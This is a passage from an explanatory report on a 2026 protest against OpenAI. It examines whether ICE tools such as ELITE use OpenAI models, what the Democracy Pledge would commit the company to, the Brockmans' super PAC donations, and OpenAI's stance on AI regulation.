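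OpenAI has the most control over a direct sale. A contractor usually uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send text to another's and receive an answer. OpenAI would know who held the account but might not know which government agency a given request was for. Closing the account would stop the work for ICE, along with everything else the contractor had built on the model. OpenAI could instead forbid immigration enforcement in its terms of use, but it would then have to trust the contractor to comply or detect violations itself.

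OpenAI could have the least control if ICE gets its models through a cloud provider. ICE might then use them under the provider's policies, as the Pentagon did through Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI could therefore end any contract with ICE, as the coalition asked, while the agency kept using its models. A demand that OpenAI prohibit the use of its models for immigration enforcement, whoever sells them, would be harder to meet without affecting ICE's use of them.

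### Other uses in Homeland Security

OpenAI's relationship with DHS began before the Trump administration's hiring drive. In March 2024 the department announced three pilot projects in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (TechYes). The pilots were meant to help investigate child sexual abuse material, train immigration officials and help local governments prepare for disasters. Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that deals with crimes such as child exploitation and human trafficking, was to run one of them. These facts do not show that OpenAI supplied ICE's pilot, or that ICE kept using the model afterwards.

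A more recent possible route is the translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. A mistranslated answer could damage someone's case, and DHS rates the tool high-impact. FedScoop's description names Microsoft's Azure but not the model that does the translating. Azure offers OpenAI's models, but it also sells translation software that does not depend on them.

ICE's plans for new AI tools may matter more to the coalition's demand than the résumé tool it has retired. The agency is building a platform called STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents), on which its developers can test language models and build tools with them. ICE expected a first release in the summer of 2026. In September, replying to a public records request from FedScoop, it wrote that "the architecture and models to be used are still being finalized". It did not disclose which AI companies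 were involved. OpenAI might therefore still have had a decision to make about ICE at the time of the rally.

The inventory is a poor basis for ruling out any use of AI, because it covers only uses that DHS considers unclassified and non-sensitive. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) also accuses DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set.

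### ELITE and the claim that OpenAI's tools help ICE "kidnap" people

A speaker at the rally claimed that ICE uses OpenAI's tools to "kidnap" community members. "Kidnap" is a judgement about the legitimacy of ICE's arrests, which a list of the software ICE uses cannot settle. The factual part of the claim is that OpenAI's technology helps ICE find or seize people.

The résumé tool does not support the speaker's claim, because it scored people who wanted to work for ICE and had nothing to do with locating immigrants. Helping an agency recruit officers arguably also helps it make arrests, which is a reasonable moral objection to supplying ICE at all, but the speaker described a much more direct connection.

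A better candidate is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from Palantir, which also makes the military's Maven system. Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people, has used ELITE since June 2025.

DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE) entry explains how the system uses a language model. Criminal records and warrants often contain addresses in forms that are hard to search. The model extracts each address and converts it to a standard format, and ELITE adds it to a "lead", a file on someone ICE may want to arrest. Officers review the leads, decide which ones they can act on and share those with other offices to plan operations.

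DHS first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, as OMB's rules require for law enforcement, then decided that it was not. It reasoned that the AI supplies only addresses, which officers check before acting. So the department gave a stricter rating to software that scored job applicants than to software that helps officers find people to deport. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the department's risk ratings were "jarring to see".

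The department has a point that extracting an address is a narrow task and that officers still decide whom to pursue. But if the model picks out an old address, or a relative's, and a hurried officer does not notice, ICE could turn up at the home of someone it was not looking for. The argument for the lower rating depends on officers catching such mistakes, and the entry gives no error rate for either the model or the officers.

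None of this establishes a role for OpenAI. DHS says the models in ELITE are "commercially available large language models" but does not name their maker. That description fits GPT-4 and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta equally well. Palantir's Maven, for example, ran Anthropic's Claude.

The same uncertainty applies to a second Palantir tool, which summarises tips from the public and suggests a category for each case. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* entry also refers only to commercial models. A tip can start an investigation, so this tool bears more directly on arrests than the résumé screener did.

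Other ICE systems are easier to separate from OpenAI. Officers in the field use an app called Mobile Fortify to compare faces and fingerprints with government records, a task that uses different technology from a language model. ICE also had a system that scored people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. It introduced the system in February 2019, before OpenAI sold access to its models, and has since retired it.

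This evidence does not prove the speaker's claim. The claim would be much stronger if Palantir or ICE named OpenAI as the supplier of the model in ELITE. It would lose most of its support if they named another company and no other enforcement tool was found to use OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI and the government have said

FedScoop's articles on the résumé tool include no comment from OpenAI. The company's statements about the GSA deal are the closest guide to its position on government customers. Altman said OpenAI was "honored to continue collaborating with GSA", and the company wrote that it wanted to give public servants its best tools "with strong safeguards". Neither statement, as Will quotes it, excludes immigration enforcement.

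OpenAI's employees could push for one. They forced the company's president to back down in a dispute. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) documented it from internal Slack messages three days after the rally. OpenAI had also weighed its staff's likely reaction before the Pentagon portal deal. Staff would find it harder to object to a sale to ICE through a contractor, because they might never hear of it.

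The government has said little about the hiring tool beyond the inventory entry. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment in January or July. In October, an ICE spokesperson described the agency's general rules after FedScoop asked about a $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services. The contract is for services that would let ICE monitor a million people. The spokesperson said that ICE's use of AI was subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that ICE would assess whether any use of AI by the contractor complied with the DHS directive on AI (FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026)).

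The directive forbids improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". But a new version, in effect since September, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and do not have to be disclosed to Congress or the public.

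DHS can change its directive, just as the customer can change the rules in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. OpenAI therefore could not rely on the directive if it wanted to let ICE use its models for office work but not for finding people to deport. It would have to write that restriction into its own terms and require resellers, cloud providers and contractors to accept it too.

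## What the Democracy Pledge would commit OpenAI to

A company that signs the Businesses for Democracy Pledge promises to give its staff information about voting, to speak out against obstacles to voting, and to oppose any attempt to stop the vote count or keep winners out of office. In the version written for Minnesota, the last promise includes closing the business. Signing would require almost nothing of OpenAI at first, but in a disputed election it could bring the company into open conflict with a government that is also its customer.

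### The text

Tending the Soil, a Minnesota coalition, has posted the full wording of the state version. *May Day Strong coalition pressures corporations to defend voting rights* (Harrison, 2026), published by the socialist news site People's World, summarises the national version.

| Subject | Minnesota text | National version, as Harrison summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Inform all staff about their rights as voters, how to register and other ways to take part | Tell workers how and where they can vote |
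| Access to voting | Publicly oppose "any efforts" to prevent or obstruct voting, and rally other businesses against them | Publicly oppose the blocking of eligible voters |
| After the vote | Publicly oppose attempts to stop the count or the seating of winners, "including closing our business" | Refuse to stay quiet if ballots go uncounted or winners go unseated |

The biggest difference is the closure clause, which Harrison may have left out only to keep the summary short. May Day Strong is comfortable with the tactic. Convergence's *Demand Democracy Defense w/ May Day Strong* (2026) quotes its pledge for individuals, which reads "No free and fair elections means No Work, No School, No Shopping". No separate Californian text is known, so the coalition outside DevDay was probably asking OpenAI to sign the national version. But if Harrison's summary is complete, OpenAI would not have had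 to promise to close.

The Minnesota text is also more specific about what signatories will oppose. Its examples include the SAVE Act, a Republican bill that would require proof of citizenship to register to vote; intimidation by armed law enforcement; and a federal takeover of elections. Signatories also promise to use their influence in trade associations and business councils.

A separate campaign in 2021 also used the name The Democracy Pledge.

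### From Minneapolis to a national campaign

The pledge came out of a winter of protest in Minneapolis and St Paul, where the Trump administration had sent immigration agents in an operation called Metro Surge. On 23 January 2026, weeks after immigration officers had killed a US citizen, Renee Good, over 700 local businesses closed for a day, according to Fortune (2026). Ulla Nilsen of Unidos MN, one of the groups protesting against Target, spoke of more than 1,000 small business owners (Minnesota Women's Press, *Consumer Boycotts Reflect Who Actually Controls the Economy*). Under the closure clause, companies would promise in advance to do something similar.

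The day after the shutdown, officers killed a second citizen, Alex Pretti. On 25 January more than 60 chief executives of Minnesota companies, including Target, Best Buy and UnitedHealth, published an open letter calling for "an immediate deescalation of tensions" (Axios, *Target, other Minnesota-based CEOs call for calm after latest shooting*, 2026). Harrison describes it as a letter to Trump, but Anderson of the Associated Press reported that the executives posted it on the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce website and appealed to state, local and federal officials.

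Activists had asked Target, Delta, Hilton and other companies to do much more by denouncing the operation, cutting their contracts with Homeland Security and keeping ICE off their premises. The Star Tribune reported that many people found the letter "mealy-mouthed", but the chamber's president, Doug Loon, thought it had "accomplished its goal" of helping to end the surge.

The pledge's supporters now cite the letter as proof that corporate statements work. Action Network's *Tell Corporate Leaders in MN*, a page for writing to the state's executives, says that when corporations speak out, "Trump listens". The letter is weak evidence for that because it appeared a day after a killing and two days after a mass protest, and its effect is very hard to separate from theirs.

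By late summer the campaigners were focusing on the election. Demonstrators outside Target's headquarters urged the company to sign the pledge and meet them before early voting began in mid-September, according to *Minnesota Coalition Calls on Corporations to Take a Stand Against Federal Surveillance* in Minnesota Women's Press. They were also protesting against a federal surveillance operation, revealed in August court filings, that had monitored meetings in churches and collected licence plate details.

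The Action Network page showed 108,569 letters sent by 23 October, more than double its goal of 50,000. The number of people who sent them may be much smaller, because each message goes to more than 60 executives. If the counter counts every copy, about 1,800 senders would have been enough to reach that total.

The Minnesota and national campaigns share at least one organiser. Veronica Mendez Moore coordinates corporate campaigns for the ICE Out of MN coalition, according to Workday Magazine, and was one of the two organisers who discussed May Day Strong's corporate campaign on Convergence's podcast. May Day Strong describes itself as a "constellation" of over 600 labour and community organisations. On 29 September, the day of the rally, it sent letters to JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, Target, Palantir and other large companies asking them to sign the pledge.

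A week of action followed, starting on 3 October. People's World's *RAPID RESPONSE* (2026) lists events including a march focused on JPMorgan Chase in New York and a protest in San Francisco about Palantir and the power company PG&E. Neither that list nor Harrison's article mentions OpenAI. The company may have received one of the other letters, but it was evidently not a main target of the national campaign. The demand that it sign seems to have come mostly from the Bay Area coalition.

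### The fears about the November election

The campaign's supporters feared that the administration would frighten people away from the polls, strike eligible voters from the rolls or refuse to accept defeat. Harrison lists several events behind these fears. The Justice Department had sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for their voter rolls. In late September the Supreme Court allowed Homeland Security to restart a citizenship database with which Texas had already wrongly flagged hundreds of citizens as non-citizens. In June, FBI agents had raided the Cleveland offices of the Ohio Organizing Collaborative, a progressive voting rights group. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had said that immigration agents could enter polling places to "serve warrants".

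The administration presents such measures as ordinary law enforcement. The Justice Department has said it wants the voter rolls to check that states keep them accurate, and Mullin cited the warrants. Non-citizens may not vote in federal elections, so checking for them has a lawful purpose. Critics are concerned about the effect on eligible voters. A database that finds some ineligible voters can also flag citizens, as the Texas case showed, and an agent with a valid warrant for one person may scare off others in the queue. Unions and civil rights organisations filed two lawsuits to keep ICE and other armed federal agents out of polling places.

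### What OpenAI would have to do

The first commitment covers only employees, and OpenAI could meet it with an email and a page on its internal website. Neither version mentions what ChatGPT tells users about voting, although those answers probably reach far more voters than a message to staff would.

The second commitment is much broader. Mullin's remark alone would probably have required a signatory of the Minnesota text to speak out, because the text mentions intimidation by armed law enforcement. OpenAI would then have publicly opposed the department that runs ICE, less than a month after agreeing a new government-wide sales deal with the General Services Administration. An appeals court had also just upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Opposing the SAVE Act would put the company against a Republican bill, which might be awkward given its leaders' political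 donations.

Read literally, "any efforts" that create obstacles would include a county's decision to close a polling station with a faulty fire alarm, which no sensible company would issue a statement about. But if signatories decide which obstacles are serious enough for a statement, they have considerable freedom to keep quiet about the awkward ones.

**Closing the business.** For OpenAI, closing could mean sending its staff home but leaving ChatGPT running, which few people outside the company would notice. It could also mean blocking ChatGPT in the United States for a day, or shutting down everything, including the API that other companies' software uses.

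OpenAI had reached annualised revenue of $25 billion in February, or about $68 million a day. The immediate loss from a full day's shutdown would probably be smaller, because many customers pay by the month and might not ask for a refund. The damage to business customers would be harder to repair. A hospital in Munich whose software depends on the API would lose access because of a dispute over an American election, and might well switch suppliers afterwards. Americans would also lose a tool that many would be using to find out what was going on.

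A complete shutdown would also affect OpenAI's government work. The military could again have its service switched off during an operation, a risk that OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon had removed. OpenAI could exempt the military, but then the government would keep its service while the public lost theirs, nearly the opposite of what the campaigners want. The most that OpenAI could promise without breaking other commitments is probably a short closure of its American consumer service, with a notice explaining why.

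The Minnesota text names no one to judge whether its conditions have been met, so each company would decide for itself. Suppose a candidate for Congress leads by 400 votes on election night, and the candidate's lawyers ask a court to exclude 3,000 postal ballots that arrived the next morning. The lawyers are plainly trying to prevent votes from being counted, but they would reply that late ballots are not valid, and the Minnesota text refers to counting all "eligible ballots". OpenAI would have to take a position on state election law before a judge had ruled.

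It could instead wait for a final court ruling or an official certification, and act only if someone defied that decision. This would work well for the promise about seating winners, because a winner would already be certified. It would work less well for the count, because a deadline could pass while the courts were still deciding.

The Minnesota text has no penalty for breaking the promise, no monitor and no end date. Campaigners could publicise a breach, and staff or customers might object, but a company that stayed silent would face no other consequence.

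Companies have made similar commitments before. In April 2021, hundreds of companies and executives, including Apple, Amazon and Facebook, signed a statement against "any discriminatory legislation" that would make voting harder (Goodkind, 2021, *Hundreds of CEOs are taking a stand against new Republican voting laws*). More than 200 companies and business groups also supported equal access to the ballot in a letter to Congress that year, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

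Five years later, the Congressional Black Caucus asked companies to reaffirm their position after the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the caucus said had left fair representation under attack. Truthout reported that the caucus wrote to over 250 corporations, around 200 of which had signed the earlier pledge. It wanted them to speak publicly against new electoral maps that it regarded as racial gerrymanders, meaning districts drawn to weaken Black voters' influence. The caucus probably would not have needed to write if the 2021 signatories had been speaking up on their own.

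Political donations are easier to track than statements. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped or reduced their giving to certain Republican and Democratic groups for the 2022 midterms. They have since resumed it, according to The Guardian's *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups* (2026). Resuming did not necessarily break a promise, but such a reversal within a few years suggests that OpenAI's signature in 2026 would be a poor guide to its conduct in 2028.

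### OpenAI's own election commitments

OpenAI's earlier promises about elections concerned its products. In February 2024 it joined other technology companies in signing the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories agreed to work against AI-generated audio, video and images that imitate candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. Like the pledge, the accord was voluntary, and it was written for the 2024 elections.

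OpenAI also published its own rules that January, in *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*. The rules barred people from using its models to build tools for political campaigning or chatbots that posed as candidates. OpenAI said ChatGPT would send Americans who asked certain questions about voting procedure to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of the states' chief election officials.

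These promises barely overlap with the pledge. The accord would cover a forged recording of a governor announcing that the polls had closed, while the pledge would cover a governor who actually closed them early. OpenAI could say nothing about that governor and still keep every promise it made in 2024. The accord suits OpenAI's abilities better, because the company can refuse to generate a fake recording but has no special power over a governor. But the coalition's fears were about officials, and better filters on ChatGPT would not have addressed those fears.

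### Should companies stay out of it?

When companies took a stand on voting laws in 2021, conservatives objected that they were siding with Democrats. Dan Schneider of the American Conservative Union called the companies "extremely shortsighted" and predicted conservative boycotts, according to The Washington Times (2021). The companies' executives said they were not taking a political stand.

Polling from that month helps explain why Republicans did not believe them. Fortune (2021) reported that 71 per cent of Republicans thought people should have to show they are serious about voting by registering in advance, and 61 per cent thought easier registration and voting would make elections less secure. More than 80 per cent of Democrats took the opposite view on both questions. A promise to oppose every obstacle to voting therefore takes a side on an issue that divides the parties, whatever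 the signatory intends. JPMorgan Chase did not sign the 2021 statement, and five years later it was among the first companies May Day Strong wrote to.

The usual reply is that companies depend on the system they would be defending. The chief executive of Ben & Jerry's writes in *Ben & Jerry's CEO* (Senf, 2026) that "No business thrives where democracy doesn't." In an interview in *Businesses Should Step Up to Defend Democracy* (Kim, 2026), the founder of Leadership Now, a business coalition, warned that companies' silence could speed up a slide into autocracy. There is also a commercial argument. News From The States, reporting on Minnesota, described silence as the corporate default but suggested that a backlash might be building against brands that seem timid.

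The objection is strong against the second commitment and much weaker against the third. People can disagree in good faith about registration deadlines or proof of citizenship. Keeping a certified winner out of office is harder to defend, and a company can oppose it without taking a view on how easy voting should be. OpenAI could sensibly refuse the second commitment and accept the third without the closure clause, but the pledge does not offer the commitments separately.

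OpenAI has another reason for caution: people ask ChatGPT about politics, and some would trust its answers on a disputed election result less if OpenAI had already declared one side in the wrong. Altman's defence of the Pentagon deal supports arguments for and against the pledge. He argued that the government should be more powerful than private companies, which implies that a company should not withdraw a widely used service to put pressure on officials. But he also wanted companies to respect the democratic process. Officials who refused to seat the winners would be abandoning that process, so by his own reasoning OpenAI would have grounds to object.

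Companies had milder options than the pledge. On the day of the rally, The Conference Board urged executives to help strengthen confidence in the midterms in *The CEO Center Calls on Business Leaders to Support Trusted Elections* (2026). Three weeks later, the American Sustainable Business Network, a smaller business group, published five commitments on democratic institutions and the rule of law in its *ASBN Statement on Midterm Elections and the Rule of Law* (2026). Such a general statement would have been much less risky for OpenAI than a promise to close, though it probably would not have satisfied the protesters.

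### The response and the midterms

OpenAI is not known to have signed the pledge or replied to the demand. May Day Strong does not appear to have published a list of signatories, so it is unclear whether any large company signed. A list would also not include any company that gave its staff voting information or criticised the plans for polling places without signing the pledge.

The Democrats won the midterms on 3 November. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about what the victory would mean for data centre construction. After the election, May Day Strong put the slogan "We Made the Election Too Big to Rig" on its website and asked supporters to write to Congress about prices and pay. The coalition would hardly have moved on to the cost of living if it believed officials were blocking the winners, so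 the situation the closure clause was written for probably did not arise. The slogan also credits voters and campaigners and does not mention the companies.

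## Political donations by OpenAI's leaders and the dispute over regulation

The organisers' release cites two gifts of $25 million each from OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. One went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump, and the other to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Press accounts of filings with the Federal Election Commission, the campaign finance regulator, support both amounts but not the release's figure of over $140 million for Leading the Future as a whole.

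### What the Brockmans paid

The couple gave to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. Their donation was the largest of that fundraising cycle and nearly a quarter of what the super PAC raised in six months, according to Field's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Donates $25 Million to Pro-Trump Super PAC*. They gave five months before OpenAI's classified deal with the Pentagon, but there is no known evidence of a connection.

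Leading the Future, a super PAC, announced that the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that federal filings list $12.5 million from each spouse. The other $25 million was due in the first quarter of 2026 and did not arrive. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times revealed the message on 30 September, the day after the rally, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The organisers therefore used the right figure, but the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wrongly treats the whole $50 million as donated.

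The $140 million is harder to explain. Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.8 million by 30 June and reported no new donations for the following three months. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Together with the Brockmans, they supplied almost all of the money. The organisers may have counted pledges, or money held by a nonprofit in the same network that does not have to name its donors. They may also have counted some money twice, when the main committee received it and again when it reached an affiliate.

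### From a donor to an advertisement

The AI industry turned to elections after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have frozen state AI laws, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). The super PAC Leading the Future then launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing and a plan to support friendly politicians in both parties, Fortune (2025) reported at the time. It wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, which is known as preemption.

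Leading the Future usually sends its money through an affiliate. It funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones, and both buy advertisements for or against candidates. Maio reports in *The Shell Game* that Think Big had $5.4 million in cash in January 2026 and American Mission had $5 million. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy.

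The network's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety and reporting rules for the biggest AI companies, and then ran for Congress in the state's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, presumably through Think Big, since the contest was a Democratic primary. The Brockmans had supplied a third of the main committee's receipts, so their share of that spending was in effect about $2.7 million.

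Bores's supporters outspent his opponents. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups that favour AI safeguards brought the total to more than $19 million. He still lost narrowly to Micah Lasher in June.

Leading the Future had defeated Bores while spending less than half as much as his supporters. But this did not give the industry a friendlier member of Congress, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His defeat may still have made other state legislators nervous about sponsoring such a law.

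Some of the network's money is harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this violates the FEC's disclosure rules.

### What the money achieved by November

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it went to primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $50.7 million in primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

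Three races give an idea of the range of Leading the Future's spending:

| Race | Spending by the network | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, special House election run-off, April | Over $686,000 | Elect the Republican, Fuller | Fuller won |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June | About $8.2 million | Defeat Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate, November | $4.8 million | Elect the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost |

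The Georgia figure comes from *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*, a newsletter by The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. The seat was normally safe for Republicans, so Fuller would probably have won anyway. In South Carolina, the Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", which suggests she thought the issue would help her. But Democrats did well across the country that night, and Graham might have lost even without any AI money in the race.

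Leading the Future, a super PAC set up to discourage AI regulation, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a spokesman for one donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving to it. They also found that it had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill to regulate AI, the AI Kill Switch Act.

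The organisers had good reason to worry about the scale of the spending, but they overestimated the super PAC's funds, and the PAC was already struggling by the day of the rally. In early October, Charles (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* that Altman considered the industry's political spending a failure.

### OpenAI, Brockman and Altman

The protesters treated the donations as OpenAI's, but the company says they were not. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity", and that OpenAI neither directed the group's activities nor had "visibility into their operations".

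No known filing contradicts OpenAI's statement. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published on the day of the rally, lists OpenAI and Altman among the companies and people who had together given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. But that total also covers nonprofits that do not disclose their donors, whereas OpenAI's statement refers to super PACs, candidates and campaigns, so both accounts could be correct. Accounts of Leading the Future's main donors do not name Altman, and the two $25 million gifts in the organisers' release came from the Brockmans alone.

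Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on the creation of the super PAC Leading the Future, which weakens the separation between it and OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane also picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane is not currently involved.

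Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May, Leamer wrote that four entities funded the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leamer later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future responded that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

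Leamer was in a position to know who paid for the project, and the messages are hard to dismiss as a slip because there were two of them. However, Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money went to the super PAC that funds Build American AI. That reading fits the public filings, but it would mean that a senior person in the network did not make the distinction between Brockman and the company that OpenAI wanted everyone else to make.

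At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees also pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. The June statement reassured some of them. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show congressional aides a posted statement that no outside group spoke for OpenAI. The statement also condemned astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look spontaneous. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

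Some employees donated to the opposing side. By mid-July, seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and the same amount to another super PAC supporting Bores. He told WIRED that years of safety research could go to waste without rules that hold companies accountable. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates.

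These sums are tiny beside $25 million, but the staff's objections probably cost Leading the Future far more than their donations did. Lovely documented how employees made Brockman back down over the second $25 million. In his June message, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The rally cannot have played a part, because Brockman had told staff of his decision more than three months earlier.

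The fact that the gifts were personal still matters to the protesters' argument. OpenAI's board could ask Brockman to stop donating, but the company cannot recover the money because it did not give it. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the damage to a company's reputation when an executive's donations overlap with its interests. The overlap is large here because Leading the Future tries to influence the laws that would govern OpenAI, and Brockman is still the company's president.

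OpenAI can also influence politics without donating. In September it hired three people with ties to both parties to work on state policy. One is Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic also funds political groups, and unlike OpenAI, it acknowledges doing so as a company. By July 2026 it had reportedly given $20 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money be spent on educating the public about AI policy and not on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

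The condition limits how a group can spend Anthropic's own money, but a gift that covers the group's educational work may make it easier for its partners to raise money for advertisements. Anyone who objects to AI companies paying for political influence therefore has grounds to object to Anthropic. However, the two networks want different policies. Public First supports stronger safeguards, while Leading the Future says it accepts federal rules but opposes policies it believes would stifle innovation.

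### Is OpenAI's support for regulation genuine?

Jane Martin, a speaker at the rally, accused OpenAI of falsely claiming to support regulation. There is some evidence for this in OpenAI's earlier record. Altman called for a federal AI regulator when he testified to Congress in 2023, while the company was quietly lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI rules, according to The Tech Oversight Project's summary of a New Yorker profile. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

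After employees complained about the Illinois bill, OpenAI then dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) also supported New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require developers to report on safety. On 9 September, less than three weeks before the rally, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also endorsed four more California bills, which cover independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

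| Measure | OpenAI | Leading the Future's network |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois liability shield | Supported it, then withdrew | Position unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Endorsed it | Build American AI endorsed it after it passed |
| New York RAISE Act | Supports it | Spent about $8.2 million against its co-author, and endorsed the act itself |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Supports it for frontier safety, once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Ran a $10 million campaign for it in 2025 |
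| Four California bills | Endorsed them after they passed the legislature | Position unclear |

The row on the RAISE Act is the most awkward for OpenAI, which praises a law while its president's money helped to defeat one of the people who wrote it. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. Without that caveat, his position would be very hard to reconcile with the company's. In October he also signed an AI safety accord, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026).

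OpenAI's endorsements are also less impressive because of their timing. The RAISE Act and SB 53 were already law when the June agenda came out, and the four California bills needed only the governor's signature. A company risks little by supporting a bill at that stage, although a governor can still veto it. OpenAI gave better evidence of a real change when it supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill that legislators were still considering and publicly called on Congress to act before the end of the session.

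Martin's charge was too strong by the time of the rally, because OpenAI had endorsed specific, binding rules, including some it had previously declined to support. Its sincerity will be easier to judge when Congress is close to passing a bill. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier safety risks, so a weak federal law could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. Martin would look right if OpenAI backed such a law, but the charge would be hard to sustain if the company held out for one at least as strict as the state laws.

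The protesters and OpenAI may also mean different things by "regulation". The company's agenda covers catastrophic risks, children, deepfakes, energy and jobs, but does not propose limiting the use of AI in war or immigration enforcement. Even if Governor Newsom signed all four California bills, they would not change what the Pentagon or ICE may do with OpenAI's models.

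## The protesters' claims about jobs, electricity and housing

Speakers at the rally also blamed OpenAI's growth for lost jobs, higher electricity bills and more expensive housing in the Bay Area. Estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs support the claim about jobs, though the effect so far is small and the bank does not estimate how much of it each AI company caused. Data centres can push up household bills, and OpenAI has signed a non-binding White House pledge to prevent that. On housing, the speakers were worried about OpenAI selling shares to the public. It had not done so by early December 2026, but it had already helped its staff sell billions of dollars of shares.

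### Jobs: where the 16,000 a month comes from

A company that buys an AI tool for customer service can lay people off or choose not to replace those who leave. It can also end up hiring, if the tool lowers its costs enough to bring in more customers. Any estimate of AI's effect on employment has to allow for all of these outcomes.

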